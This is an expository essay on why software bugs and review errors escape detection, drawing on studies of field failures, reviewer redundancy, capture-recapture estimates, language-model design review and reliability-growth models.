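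*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 post-release bugs with as many pre-release bugs from the same open-source projects. The post-release bugs tended to be in older code that developers had changed often. The code's history distinguished the two groups better than its structure did, particularly in Java. In C and C++, the post-release bugs also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes, while in Java the effort was more uniform.

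Cotroneo and colleagues used automatic rules to sort so many bugs. They assumed that a report came from a user after release if it contained a phrase such as "steps to reproduce", and that the bug was found before release if the report mentioned a failed test. They checked 400 cases by hand and found only 12 wrong. Part of the difference in age may still come from the comparison itself, because the code around a bug has had more time to age and change if people find the bug only after release.

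Rwemalika and colleagues also examined how well tools that scan code without running it detect the two groups of bugs, but neither team measured how hard the bugs were for readers or testers to find. The size of a fix is a poor measure of that difficulty. The binary search bug went unnoticed for decades even though it was on a single line, while a feature that fails for every user on the first day may take weeks to repair. The differences in fixes and code history show that escaped bugs differ from caught ones, but not that they were harder to find.

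### Hard to reproduce or easy to test

Two studies of failures in released software tried to judge directly how hard the bugs were to detect, and reached opposite conclusions. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 567 bug reports for the office software OpenOffice, the web content system Nuxeo and three plugins for the programming tool Eclipse. They studied 119 of the bugs in detail to find out why testing had not exposed them before release. If they found something that made a failure extremely hard to provoke in the developers' own environment, they labelled the bug "field-intrinsic"; otherwise they labelled it "bad testing". They classed 83 of the 119 bugs (70%) as field-intrinsic.

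The most common obstacle was the number of possible combinations. In OpenOffice, for example, text between brackets disappeared if it was in Verdana and the user changed the paragraph to bold italics. A tester could try this combination in seconds, but would have to pick it out of millions of combinations of fonts, characters and formats. Only two of the bugs depended on conditions that the developers could not have created, because both involved other software that did not yet exist when they ran their tests.

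Many of these failures were also hard to notice. In 44 of the 83 cases, the program kept running and users could recognise the failure only if they already knew the correct result. A test could have triggered such a failure and still passed. But of the 70 failures whose steps Gazzola and colleagues could count, 54 took at most three user actions to reproduce once the right files and settings were in place.

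*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five systems that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 44 of the 48, the software correctly detected a minor error but then handled it wrongly.

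Yuan and colleagues judged that simple checks would have exposed the bugs behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was trivial and a reader could have seen it without knowing the system. Some error handlers, the code that runs when something goes wrong, were empty or only wrote a line to a log. Others shut down the whole system over a minor problem. One that took down a cluster of 4,000 machines contained little more than a "TODO" comment in place of the intended code. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have revealed the bug. Complex mistakes in error handling accounted for 34%, and the remaining 8% had other causes.

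| | Gazzola and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failures studied | 119 in desktop and web applications | 48 catastrophic ones in distributed systems |
| Standard for "easy" | No obvious obstacle to provoking the failure before release | A simple check of the error-handling code would expose the bug |
| Easy | 30% | 58% |
| Not easy | 70% | 42% |

Allowing for sample size, the easy share is roughly 22% to 38% in the first study and 44% to 72% in the second, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The studies also looked at different software, but much of the disagreement comes from the standards the researchers applied.

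Of the 198 failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 77% needed more than one event to trigger them, and in most of those the events had to happen in a particular order. In one case, a server died just after taking charge of some data, and a second server then took over before the records had caught up. This rare sequence activated an error handler that shut down the entire database. By Gazzola and colleagues' standard, the bug would probably count as hard, because testers would have to find the right sequence among an enormous number. People testing the system from outside had almost no chance of finding it, but a test that called the handler directly would have exposed it every time.

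Some bugs that Gazzola and colleagues considered hard may have been easier to catch. One Eclipse plugin failed on folders whose names ended in a space. They classed this as an unknown condition because the specification did not mention such names, but a tester with a standard list of awkward file names might well have tried one. Gazzola and colleagues consider their 70% estimate cautious because incomplete bug reports may have hidden some obstacles, but it would have been lower if they had assumed more inventive testers.

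More than half of the most damaging failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample came from bugs that were easy to detect by the right method. Surviving errors can therefore be very harmful without being subtle. The study does not show whether easy bugs do more harm than hard ones on average, because it does not give the share of easy bugs among the less serious failures.

### Errors that nobody looks at

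Trivial mistakes in error handlers survived in systems that had been through extensive testing. Yuan and colleagues then wrote a simple tool, Aspirator, that scans code for three patterns of such mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine widely used systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. The developers have confirmed or fixed 143 of these cases. The bugs were not hard to see, but people had not looked for them in that part of the code.

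An experiment on code review isolated the effect of attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug affected a rule meant to give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount.

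When the file containing the bug came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The bug and the comment above it, which stated the correct rule, were the same in both cases. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most did not think the file's position had affected whether they found the bug.

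The other planted bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program miscalculate shipping costs to the UK. Participants found it 26 times out of 50 when it came first and 24 times out of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for an effect on detection therefore comes from only one of the two bugs. However, Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task, so the results leave out the least attentive reviewers.

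GitHub lists the files in a proposed change alphabetically. Across 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, files that appeared later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test. If fewer comments mean less attention, a bug's chance of surviving review depends partly on the name of the file it is in.

The Chromium OS data contain similar hints. Paul and colleagues used a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching a defect. The odds of catching one were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, and the researchers suggest that reviewers check bug fixes more carefully. The odds were lower when a change touched more directories. They were also lower when the reviewer had done more reviews in the past, and the researchers mention tiredness and haste as possible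 reasons. These are correlations, and other differences between the changes could explain them.

Unlike difficulty, inattention lowers the share of hard errors among those that survive review. Suppose the reviewer reads only 70% of the earlier document, which has 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones. The unread part keeps all of its errors, 24 easy and 6 hard. In the part the reviewer reads, about 6 easy errors and 13 hard ones survive. Hard errors then make up 39% of the surviving errors, compared with 69% if the reviewer had read everything. About four-fifths of the surviving easy errors are in the unread part.

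This assumes that reviewers skip pages regardless of what is on them. They may well skip the longest and most tangled files, and if those hold more of the hard errors, inattention will raise the share of hard errors among those that survive instead of lowering it. To separate errors missed through inattention from errors missed because they were hard to see, researchers need to know what each reviewer looked at. This is easier to track when the reviewer is an AI. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) sorts the vulnerabilities that AI reviewers missed by whether the reviewer ever opened a file at fault. Most studies of human reviewers have no such record.

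### How much difficulty explains

Difficulty could account for up to 70% of escaped bugs on Gazzola and colleagues' figures, and up to 42% of catastrophic failures on Yuan and colleagues' figures. An ordinary check would have exposed the remaining 30% and 58%, respectively. No single percentage can be right for all software, because the share that counts as hard to detect depends on which check is used as the standard. If the standard is the tests a team actually ran, almost every escaped bug was hard to detect, because those tests would probably have caught an easy one. The claim that surviving errors are hard to detect is then true almost by definition. It is informative only if the standard is a check the team could reasonably have made.

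These percentages do not contradict enrichment, even where easy bugs are the majority. If 95% of the bugs in the distributed systems were easy before any testing, and 58% of those behind the catastrophic failures were easy, the ratio of hard to easy bugs rose about fourteenfold. If 58% had been easy from the start, there would have been no enrichment. Yuan and colleagues' data are consistent with both possibilities because they include only failures, not the bugs that testing had already removed.

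## Why a second reviewer removes fewer errors than expected

Teams often ask a second person to review the same work to catch what the first missed. In the earlier example, with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, a single reviewer missed 26% of the total. Two such reviewers would both miss about 17 errors, even if they worked at the same time and never compared notes. Multiplying 26% by 26% gives only about 7, which is too low.

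### The joint-miss formula

An error with detection probability *p* gets past one reviewer with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewers work independently, it gets past both with probability (1 − *p*)². The share of all errors that both miss is the average of that square. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and 1 − *p* has the same variance as *p*, so

P(both miss) = (1 − μ)² + σ²

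In the example, both reviewers miss 0.0676 + 0.1024 = 0.17 of the errors. Multiplying their miss rates gives only the 0.0676, and the variance accounts for about 10 more missed errors per 100.

For any given error, the two reviewers' misses are independent. But an error one reviewer missed is probably hard to find, so the other misses it 65% of the time instead of 26%. Multiplying the miss rates would be correct only if every error were equally hard to find. Otherwise it underestimates how many errors remain, and by more as reviewers are added. Four reviewers would leave about 13 errors, while multiplying the rates gives fewer than one.

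Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for programs instead of reviewers. To make a critical system more reliable, engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and accept the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee called the share of possible programs that would fail on a given input θ. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which again equals the square of θ's mean plus its variance. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for every input.

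They compare this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under the other. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, but by Eckhardt and Lee's formula it takes seventeen.

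### When the two checks differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, and showed that their programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to reviews and tests. For two methods A and B, the formula becomes

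P(both miss) = (1 − μ_A)(1 − μ_B) + Cov(p_A, p_B)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those errors tend to be easy for B, in which case the two methods together miss fewer errors than multiplication predicts. Littlewood and colleagues concede that negative covariance is probably rare among separately written programs, but they think it is more plausible for fault-finding methods.

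An experiment on railway signalling software illustrates the point. Students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it, and 27 checkers and 36 testers then worked on two programs. Each program contained eight seeded faults, modelled on faults the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

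| Share of faults missed by | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Nobody in the experiment used both methods. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs from the individual results, assuming that the two people's misses are independent for any given fault. In Program 2 the covariance was negative, so a checker and a tester together would miss fewer faults than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two checkers or two testers.

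Part of the difference came from one kind of fault. Signalling engineers use a rule to turn the permitted routes on a track plan into labels that a computer can read. They made mistakes when writing these labels and when checking each other's. In the experiment, checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that used such labels, and testers missed 29%. Checkers missed 33% of all other faults, and testers missed 55%. Only four of the sixteen faults involved the labels, so the percentages are rough, but a second checker would have been a poor choice for finding these faults.

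### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two reviewers report many of the same errors, a team may take this as a sign that few remain. Capture-recapture turns that intuition into a number. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the first sample was probably about a tenth of the population. For two reviewers who find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

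N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In the 100-error example, each reviewer finds 74 errors, and 65 of those are the same. The estimated total is 74² / 65, or about 84 errors. Together the reviewers have found 83, so the estimate implies that about 1 error remains, when there are actually 17.

The estimate fails because almost all of the 65 shared errors are easy to detect. The reviewers agree on nearly everything they find, but the team can infer very little from this about the errors they rarely find. In general, the estimate equals the true total multiplied by μ² / (μ² + σ²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the detection probability, so any variation in that probability makes the estimate too low. Here the estimated total is only 16% too low, but the estimated number of remaining errors, which is what the team wants to know, is 93% too low.

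El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, found the same bias in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one case, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 20 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. Two inspectors together found about 20 defects on average, and the standard formula's median estimate of the total was 21. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate was only 3% too low.

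El Emam and Laitenberger argue that a biased estimate can still be useful, because a team often needs to decide only whether to inspect the document again. Suppose its target is to find 57% of the defects and it has found 20 out of 30. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the team would still conclude correctly that it had met the target. They recommend Chapman's version of the formula, which gives an answer even when the inspectors find no defects in common. In the case with 10 hard defects, however, a team with a target of 70% would wrongly conclude that it had met the target, because it would have found 67% of the defects but the estimate would put the figure at over 90%.

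Real inspections give similar results. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tried several estimators on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. For four or more, they recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues cover in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* make the same recommendation.

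The true totals in such studies are also uncertain. For NASA's own documents, Briand and colleagues counted the defects found later in development. That total leaves out any defects nobody had found by then, so the estimates may have been further off than they appeared.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They proposed separating the faults that many inspectors found from those that few found, and correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. This may help a team whose documents resemble its earlier ones, but the factor can't be calculated from the overlap between reviewers.

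With seeded errors, a team needs only one reviewer, but it must assume that the reviewer finds the same share of real errors as of planted ones. Briand and colleagues cite the reliability researcher John Musa, who argued that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If so, this method also underestimates how many errors remain.

### Why more data does not settle the number

Results from two equally good reviewers are not enough to determine the total number of errors. The number each reviewer finds gives *N*μ = 74, and the overlap gives *N*(μ² + σ²) = 65, but these two equations have three unknowns, *N*, μ and σ². A document with 84 errors, each with a detection probability of 0.88, would produce the same results on average as the one with 100. So would a document with those 84 errors and a thousand more that neither reviewer could ever find. The estimate of 84 is therefore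 the lowest total that fits the data, and the data provide no upper limit.

More reviewers provide more equations, but Link (2003) proved in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that two reasonable assumptions about how detection probabilities vary can still predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. Even a huge sample would not show which assumption is right.

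*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two example populations over six rounds of trapping, equivalent to six reviewers. In the first, detection probabilities are spread evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76. In the second, every animal has one of three probabilities: 0.16, 0.45 or 0.69. Among animals caught at least once, the proportions caught once, twice and so on are exactly the same in both populations. But if biologists have caught 100 animals, they have missed about 22 in the first population and 15 in the second. Every animal in both populations has at least a 5% chance of being caught during the six rounds, so the result doesn't depend on animals that are impossible to catch.

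The results from six reviewers depend only on the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*⁶. If all six averages in one population are the same multiple of those in another, the errors that reviewers find look identical, but the number they miss differs. A seventh reviewer adds only one more average to match.

The difference can be much larger. Link also compares two standard families of distributions, the logit-normal and the beta, over five rounds of trapping. They predict such similar data that only an enormous sample could distinguish them. Yet for 100 animals caught, one implies 83 unseen animals and the other 156.

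Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the data do determine the total within several families of curves that statisticians commonly use. Link had already accepted this for the beta family, but objected that an analyst rarely has grounds for choosing one family over another. The objection seems right for reviews, because nobody knows in advance how detection probabilities are distributed across a document's errors. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that when this distribution is unknown, one standard way of estimating the undetected share settles on a lower bound. Such an estimate may give a team reason to run another review, but it can never justify stopping, because the true share could be higher.

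### More reviewers and more teams

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested the value of extra reviewers on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. Single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than pairs did, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two teams also did no better than one team with the same total number of reviewers.

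Errors that are hard for every reviewer to find could produce this result. In the 100-error example, four reviewers find 87 errors and two find 83, a difference probably too small for a study of this size to detect. But if reviewers all find the easy defects and miss the hard ones, they should find many of the same defects. The Lucent reviewers had hardly any in common, and in the typical inspection no two had noted the same defect before they met. Porter and colleagues rejected capture-recapture partly for this reason.

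Something else must therefore have cancelled the benefit of the extra reviewers. Individual reviewers in teams of four found about as many defects while preparing as those in pairs. However, the larger teams dismissed more of the reported issues in meetings, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were real defects. Chance may also have played a part, since only 13 inspections had four reviewers and a typical piece of code, about 300 lines long, yielded three or four real defects. The experiment is good evidence that larger teams don't automatically find more defects, but it provides little evidence about why. It also can't show what share of the defects all the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained.

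### Repeated review by language models

Language models have made extra reviews easy to get, and the same model can review a document repeatedly with no memory of its earlier attempts. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much this helps. The title refers to a workflow released by Google in which a developer drafts a software design in a long conversation with an AI model (the elephant), and new sessions without access to that conversation (the goldfish) review the design.

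Farrag had an AI model plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents, and had another AI session write a drafting conversation to go with each document. Three of the defects were decisions left out of the document, three contradicted something agreed only in the conversation, and three were visible in the document itself, such as contradictory statements. Anthropic's Opus model then reviewed every document six times, each time in a fresh session. Three reviews used the document alone, and the other three also included the conversation, presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. A panel of three models judged which defects each review had reported.

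With the document alone, Opus found 62% of the omitted decisions. If its misses had been independent, all three runs would have missed only about 7 of the 141 omissions, but they missed 43. When two runs missed an omission, the third found it in 11 of 140 cases (8%). Pooling all three runs raised the share of omissions found from 62% to only 70%.

A single review that included the conversation found 95%. It found the omission in 121 of the 140 cases where two document-only runs had missed it. It also found 416 of the 423 conflicts with the conversation, counting each planted defect once per run, while the document-only reviews found one. The document-only result is not very informative, because Farrag had discarded any planted conflict that trial reviewers could spot without the conversation. The two kinds of review found similar shares of the defects visible in the document, 87.5% with the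 conversation and 88.4% without it.

In Farrag's data, Opus and MiMo, a model from another provider, each carried out Google's five-stage review using only the document. MiMo found 70 of the 98 omissions that Opus had found in at least one of its simple reviews, but only 7 of the 43 that Opus had missed every time. Opus did about as well with the five-stage procedure, finding 67 of the 98 and 9 of the 43. So the two models mostly missed the same omissions. The comparison is not clean, because the models ran in different review software. A document may contain few clues to what is missing, whichever model reads it, so two models may well overlap less in what they miss when they look for mistakes in the text itself.

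The extra information in the conversation probably made the difference. On 11 documents with a real defect that somebody had later corrected, Farrag supplied conversations that contained nothing beyond the document. The reviewer with the conversation found 3 of the defects, and the one without it found 4. The experiment does not show that authors are good reviewers of their own work, because the reviewer with the conversation had not written the design. The scripted conversations also stated each decision plainly, which real ones may not.

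A reviewer who wasn't there when a design was drafted can still check whether it makes sense to an outsider. But if the agreement to use a 60-second timeout is recorded only in a conversation the reviewers haven't seen, adding more reviewers won't reveal that the design's five-minute timeout is wrong.

### Choosing a second check

The value of a second check depends on how many of the errors missed by the first check it finds, so its overall catch rate is a poor guide. The test described earlier, which is good at finding hard errors but bad at finding easy ones, would find only 26 of the 100 errors if used alone, while a reader would find 74. But when used after a first reader, the test leaves fewer errors than a second reader does.

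Littlewood and colleagues show that using methods A and B once each misses no more errors than the average of using A twice and using B twice. The gain over that average is half the mean squared difference between the two methods' probabilities of detecting each error, so it can't be negative. In the second railway program, two checkers missed 25.3% of the faults and two testers missed 32.9%, an average of 29.1%. A checker and a tester missed 17.9%, a gain of about 11 percentage points.

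If using review method A twice works as well as using method B twice, using each once works at least as well, and it works better whenever their detection probabilities differ. If one method is much stronger, repeating it can still be the better choice. For example, a tool that finds 1% of every kind of error adds almost nothing after a good reader, and a second reader would add more.

Two people with different job titles may miss nearly the same errors if they read the same pages with the same questions. In Farrag's experiment, the same model was a far better second check when it had a different source of information. To find a check that catches different errors, a team can collect errors that its usual review missed and try each candidate check on them. The most useful check finds the most of those errors for the effort it takes, even if it would do badly on errors the usual review already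 catches.

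## Why surviving errors tend to surface late

People find some of the errors that review missed when they use the work. An error that causes a failure every week soon attracts complaints and gets repaired, but one that causes a failure once in ten years may remain until the product is retired. The errors left after long use are therefore mostly ones that rarely cause failures, just as the errors left after review are mostly hard to detect.

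An error can be very hard for a reviewer to see and still cause failures constantly, so the errors reviewers miss don't necessarily surface late.

### Errors that cause frequent failures go first

Suppose an error has trigger rate λ, and somebody finds and removes it the first time it causes a failure. If people use the work in much the same way from day to day, the probability that the error is still there after time *t* is

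e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. This is the equivalent, for continuous time, of the probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ that an error survives *n* passes of review. An error that causes a failure every 10 days on average has a 5% chance of lasting 30 days. An error that causes one every 1,000 days has a 97% chance.

In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 80% of a population leaves at a rate of 0.06 per unit of time and the other 20% at a rate of 0.01. Their example concerned released prisoners, some of whom are more likely than others to reoffend. The same rates, taken per day, could describe 100 errors, of which 80 each cause a failure about every 17 days on average and 20 each cause one every 100 days.

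| Day | Frequent errors left | Rare errors left | Discovery rate per remaining error | Discoveries per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.050 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 0.037 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 0.022 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.011 | 0.09 |

By day 50 the discovery rate per remaining error has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.022, although no individual error has become harder to find. It keeps falling towards 0.01, the rate for the rare errors. Discoveries per day have dropped to 7% of their original level, so a team that overlooked the falling rate would estimate that 7 errors remain, when there are 16.

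Vaupel and Yashin suggest that the same effect helps explain why geologists had to drill further and further over a century to find the same amount of oil. The geologists probably found the largest and most accessible fields first.

Vaupel and Yashin show that the overall rate can also rise again if one group leaves at a steady rate while the other group's rate climbs, and that anyone who stopped watching early would see only the decline. The binary search bug's trigger rate climbed this way as lists grew longer.

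### How long a surviving error is likely to last

Littlewood doubted that every repair improves a program equally, because the errors contributing most to its failure rate tend to show themselves first. Littlewood's own model gives each error a separate trigger rate from a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities above zero. Abdel Ghaly (1986) sets out the mathematics. With shape α and rate β, the height of the curve at λ is proportional to

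λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

and the mean trigger rate is α/β. Multiplying the curve by the survival probability e^(−λt) changes β to β + *t* and leaves α alone. The errors that survive for time *t* therefore follow another gamma distribution, and their mean trigger rate is

α / (β + t)

An error with trigger rate λ takes 1/λ to cause a failure, on average. If α is above 1, averaging 1/λ over the surviving errors gives their mean further wait:

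(β + t) / (α − 1)

The expected remaining wait grows with the time an error has already survived. For example, if α is 2 and β is 100 days, the mean wait for a new error is 100 days, but an error that has already lasted 400 days will last another 500 days on average. The error hasn't changed, but its survival is evidence that its trigger rate was low from the start.

If α is 1 or less, so many errors have trigger rates close to zero that the mean wait is infinite. But the median wait is finite, and when α is 1 it equals β + *t*. If β is 100 days, an error that has lasted 400 days then has an even chance of lasting another 500.

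The same reasoning applies to a whole program. If all errors had the same known trigger rate, the program's expected failure rate would change only when an error was repaired. In Littlewood's model, it also falls with each day that passes without a failure, because that is further evidence that the remaining errors have low trigger rates. With ten errors left and the values above, the expected failure rate is 0.04 per day on day 400. If there are no failures in the next 500 days, it drops to 0.02.

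*Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) describes this way of assigning trigger rates as rather ad hoc. That is a fair criticism of the exact formulas, since a major attraction of the gamma distribution is its simple algebra. But with any distribution, the mean trigger rate among surviving errors falls whenever their rates differ, just as the mean detection probability does. The trigger rate's mean falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates.

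Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how slowly reliability can improve as testing continues. They used a reliability model to analyse failures during tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini report that they consistently see such diminishing returns in their work.

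### A limit on the failure rate

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a limit on how much the surviving errors can contribute to a program's failure rate. The limit can be calculated without knowing any error's trigger rate.

An error can cause failures after time *t* only if it is still there. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore its trigger rate times its chance of survival, λ × e^(−λt). If λ is high, this is small because somebody has almost certainly removed the error. If λ is low, it is small because the error hardly ever causes a failure. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λt) × (1 − λt). This is zero when λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is

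1 / (et)

The table shows the contributions of four errors after 1,000 hours of use.

| Trigger rate per hour | Chance of surviving 1,000 hours | Expected contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | One per 2.2 million hours |
| 0.001 | 37% | One per 2,700 hours |
| 0.0001 | 90% | One per 11,000 hours |
| 0.00001 | 99% | One per 101,000 hours |

The error that contributes most to a program's failure rate is the one whose average time to failure equals the time the program has been in use. After 10,000 hours, that is an error with a trigger rate of 0.0001 per hour. If trigger rates vary widely, a program that has run for ten years will tend to fail because of errors that show up about once a decade.

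For a program that starts with *N* errors, the expected failure rate after time *t* is at most *N*/(e*t*). With 100 errors, the limit is one failure every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and one every 272 hours after 10,000. To be sure of averaging 10,000 hours between failures, users would need to run the program for about 368,000 hours, with somebody fixing every error that appeared. That would take 42 years on one machine, or about 15 days on a thousand machines.

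The formula also gives a minimum for *N*. At the end of Littlewood and Strigini's data, the running time was about 70 times the estimated mean time to failure. If Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions hold, the program must have started with at least 70 × e errors, or about 190, although testers had seen only 130 failures.

The actual failure rate equals the limit only if every error has a trigger rate of exactly 1/*t*, which can be true at only one moment. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the errors' trigger rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times too high. They expect it to be less than ten times too high for most realistic software.

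They also assume that people use the program in a stable way, and that somebody correctly repairs each error after its first failure. If each error has to cause *d* failures before anyone can diagnose it, the limit becomes *d* times higher. If a repair introduces a new error, that error's clock starts at the repair. This may happen often. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, report that when Ed Adams of IBM traced the failures in nine of the company's products, most came from attempts to fix earlier failures. When people begin using the program in a new way, the clock also restarts for errors that only the new use can trigger.

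Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit against several sets of data. In the best-controlled case, testers ran three versions of a program, with 31 faults in total, on random inputs whose distribution was known and stable. Most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. In telephone switches, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped after long use, apparently because new customers used the equipment differently. The agreement there is weaker evidence because the number of errors in the switches was a guess, 50% above the number known.

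Bishop and Bloomfield also tried a tighter limit for the switches that uses the failure rate at the start of operation. The rate fell from about one failure a day to about one a year, which the limit predicted to within a factor of three.

A limit of this kind is no substitute for an estimate. In Bishop's aviation example, tests can only show that each critical system fails catastrophically no more than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would mean about 500,000 fatal accidents annually. There are actually around 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. The systems must be far more reliable than testing alone could establish, perhaps because they contain very few errors.

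### Why large programs improve slowly

Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached a similar result in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They wanted to explain why the probability that a large program fails test number *t* falls roughly as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant for that program, even though the chance that any one bug survives falls exponentially. Under this pattern, halving the failure rate always requires doubling the total amount of testing.

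Brady and colleagues present their argument in the language of thermodynamics, but the first part only compares the current failure rate with the average so far. Every failed test leads to the removal of a bug, so the average failure rate is the number of bugs removed divided by *t*. The failure rate keeps falling as bugs are removed, so the current rate cannot be higher than that average, which is always less than the original number of bugs divided by *t*. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit is lower by a factor of *e* because they use the exact shape of the exponential curve.

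In the second part, Brady and colleagues argue that the failure rate of a large program stays close to *k*/*t* over a wide range. This claim needs a stronger assumption. If all bugs had the same trigger rate, the failure rate would fall exponentially after enough testing. It stays close to *k*/*t* only if the trigger rates span many powers of ten, with about the same number of bugs in each. Every tenfold increase in testing then exposes about the same number of bugs. If *k* is 10, testers find about 23 bugs between the 100th test and the 1,000th, and about 23 more between the 1,000th and the 10,000th. Over the same period, the chance that a test fails drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000.

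Rarely run code causes as many failures as similar code that runs all the time, if the chance of failure per run is inversely proportional to the number of times the code has already run. Suppose every test runs one part of a program, but only one test in 50 runs a second, similar part. After 10,000 tests, the second part has run only 200 times, so it is 50 times as likely to fail when it does run. But it runs one-fiftieth as often, so both parts cause about the same number of failures.

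### Bug frequencies at IBM

The evidence that trigger rates vary widely comes largely from the IBM data, which Adams published in 1984. Adams examined several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills sort the bugs by the average time a user would wait between failures caused by each one. The table gives their averages over the nine products.

| Years of use between failures | Share of bugs | Share of failures |
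|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 62% of the bugs but account for 3% of the failures that a typical user would see. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the bugs and account for 54% of the failures. The rarest class made up between 31% and 34% of the bugs in every product, even though the products differed greatly in purpose.

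The 5,000-year figure is an estimate. *Software Metrics Programs* suggests that only one user, out of many thousands, ever saw a typical failure of this kind, and a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. The table also omits bugs that no user had triggered, so the true share of extremely rare bugs is probably higher.

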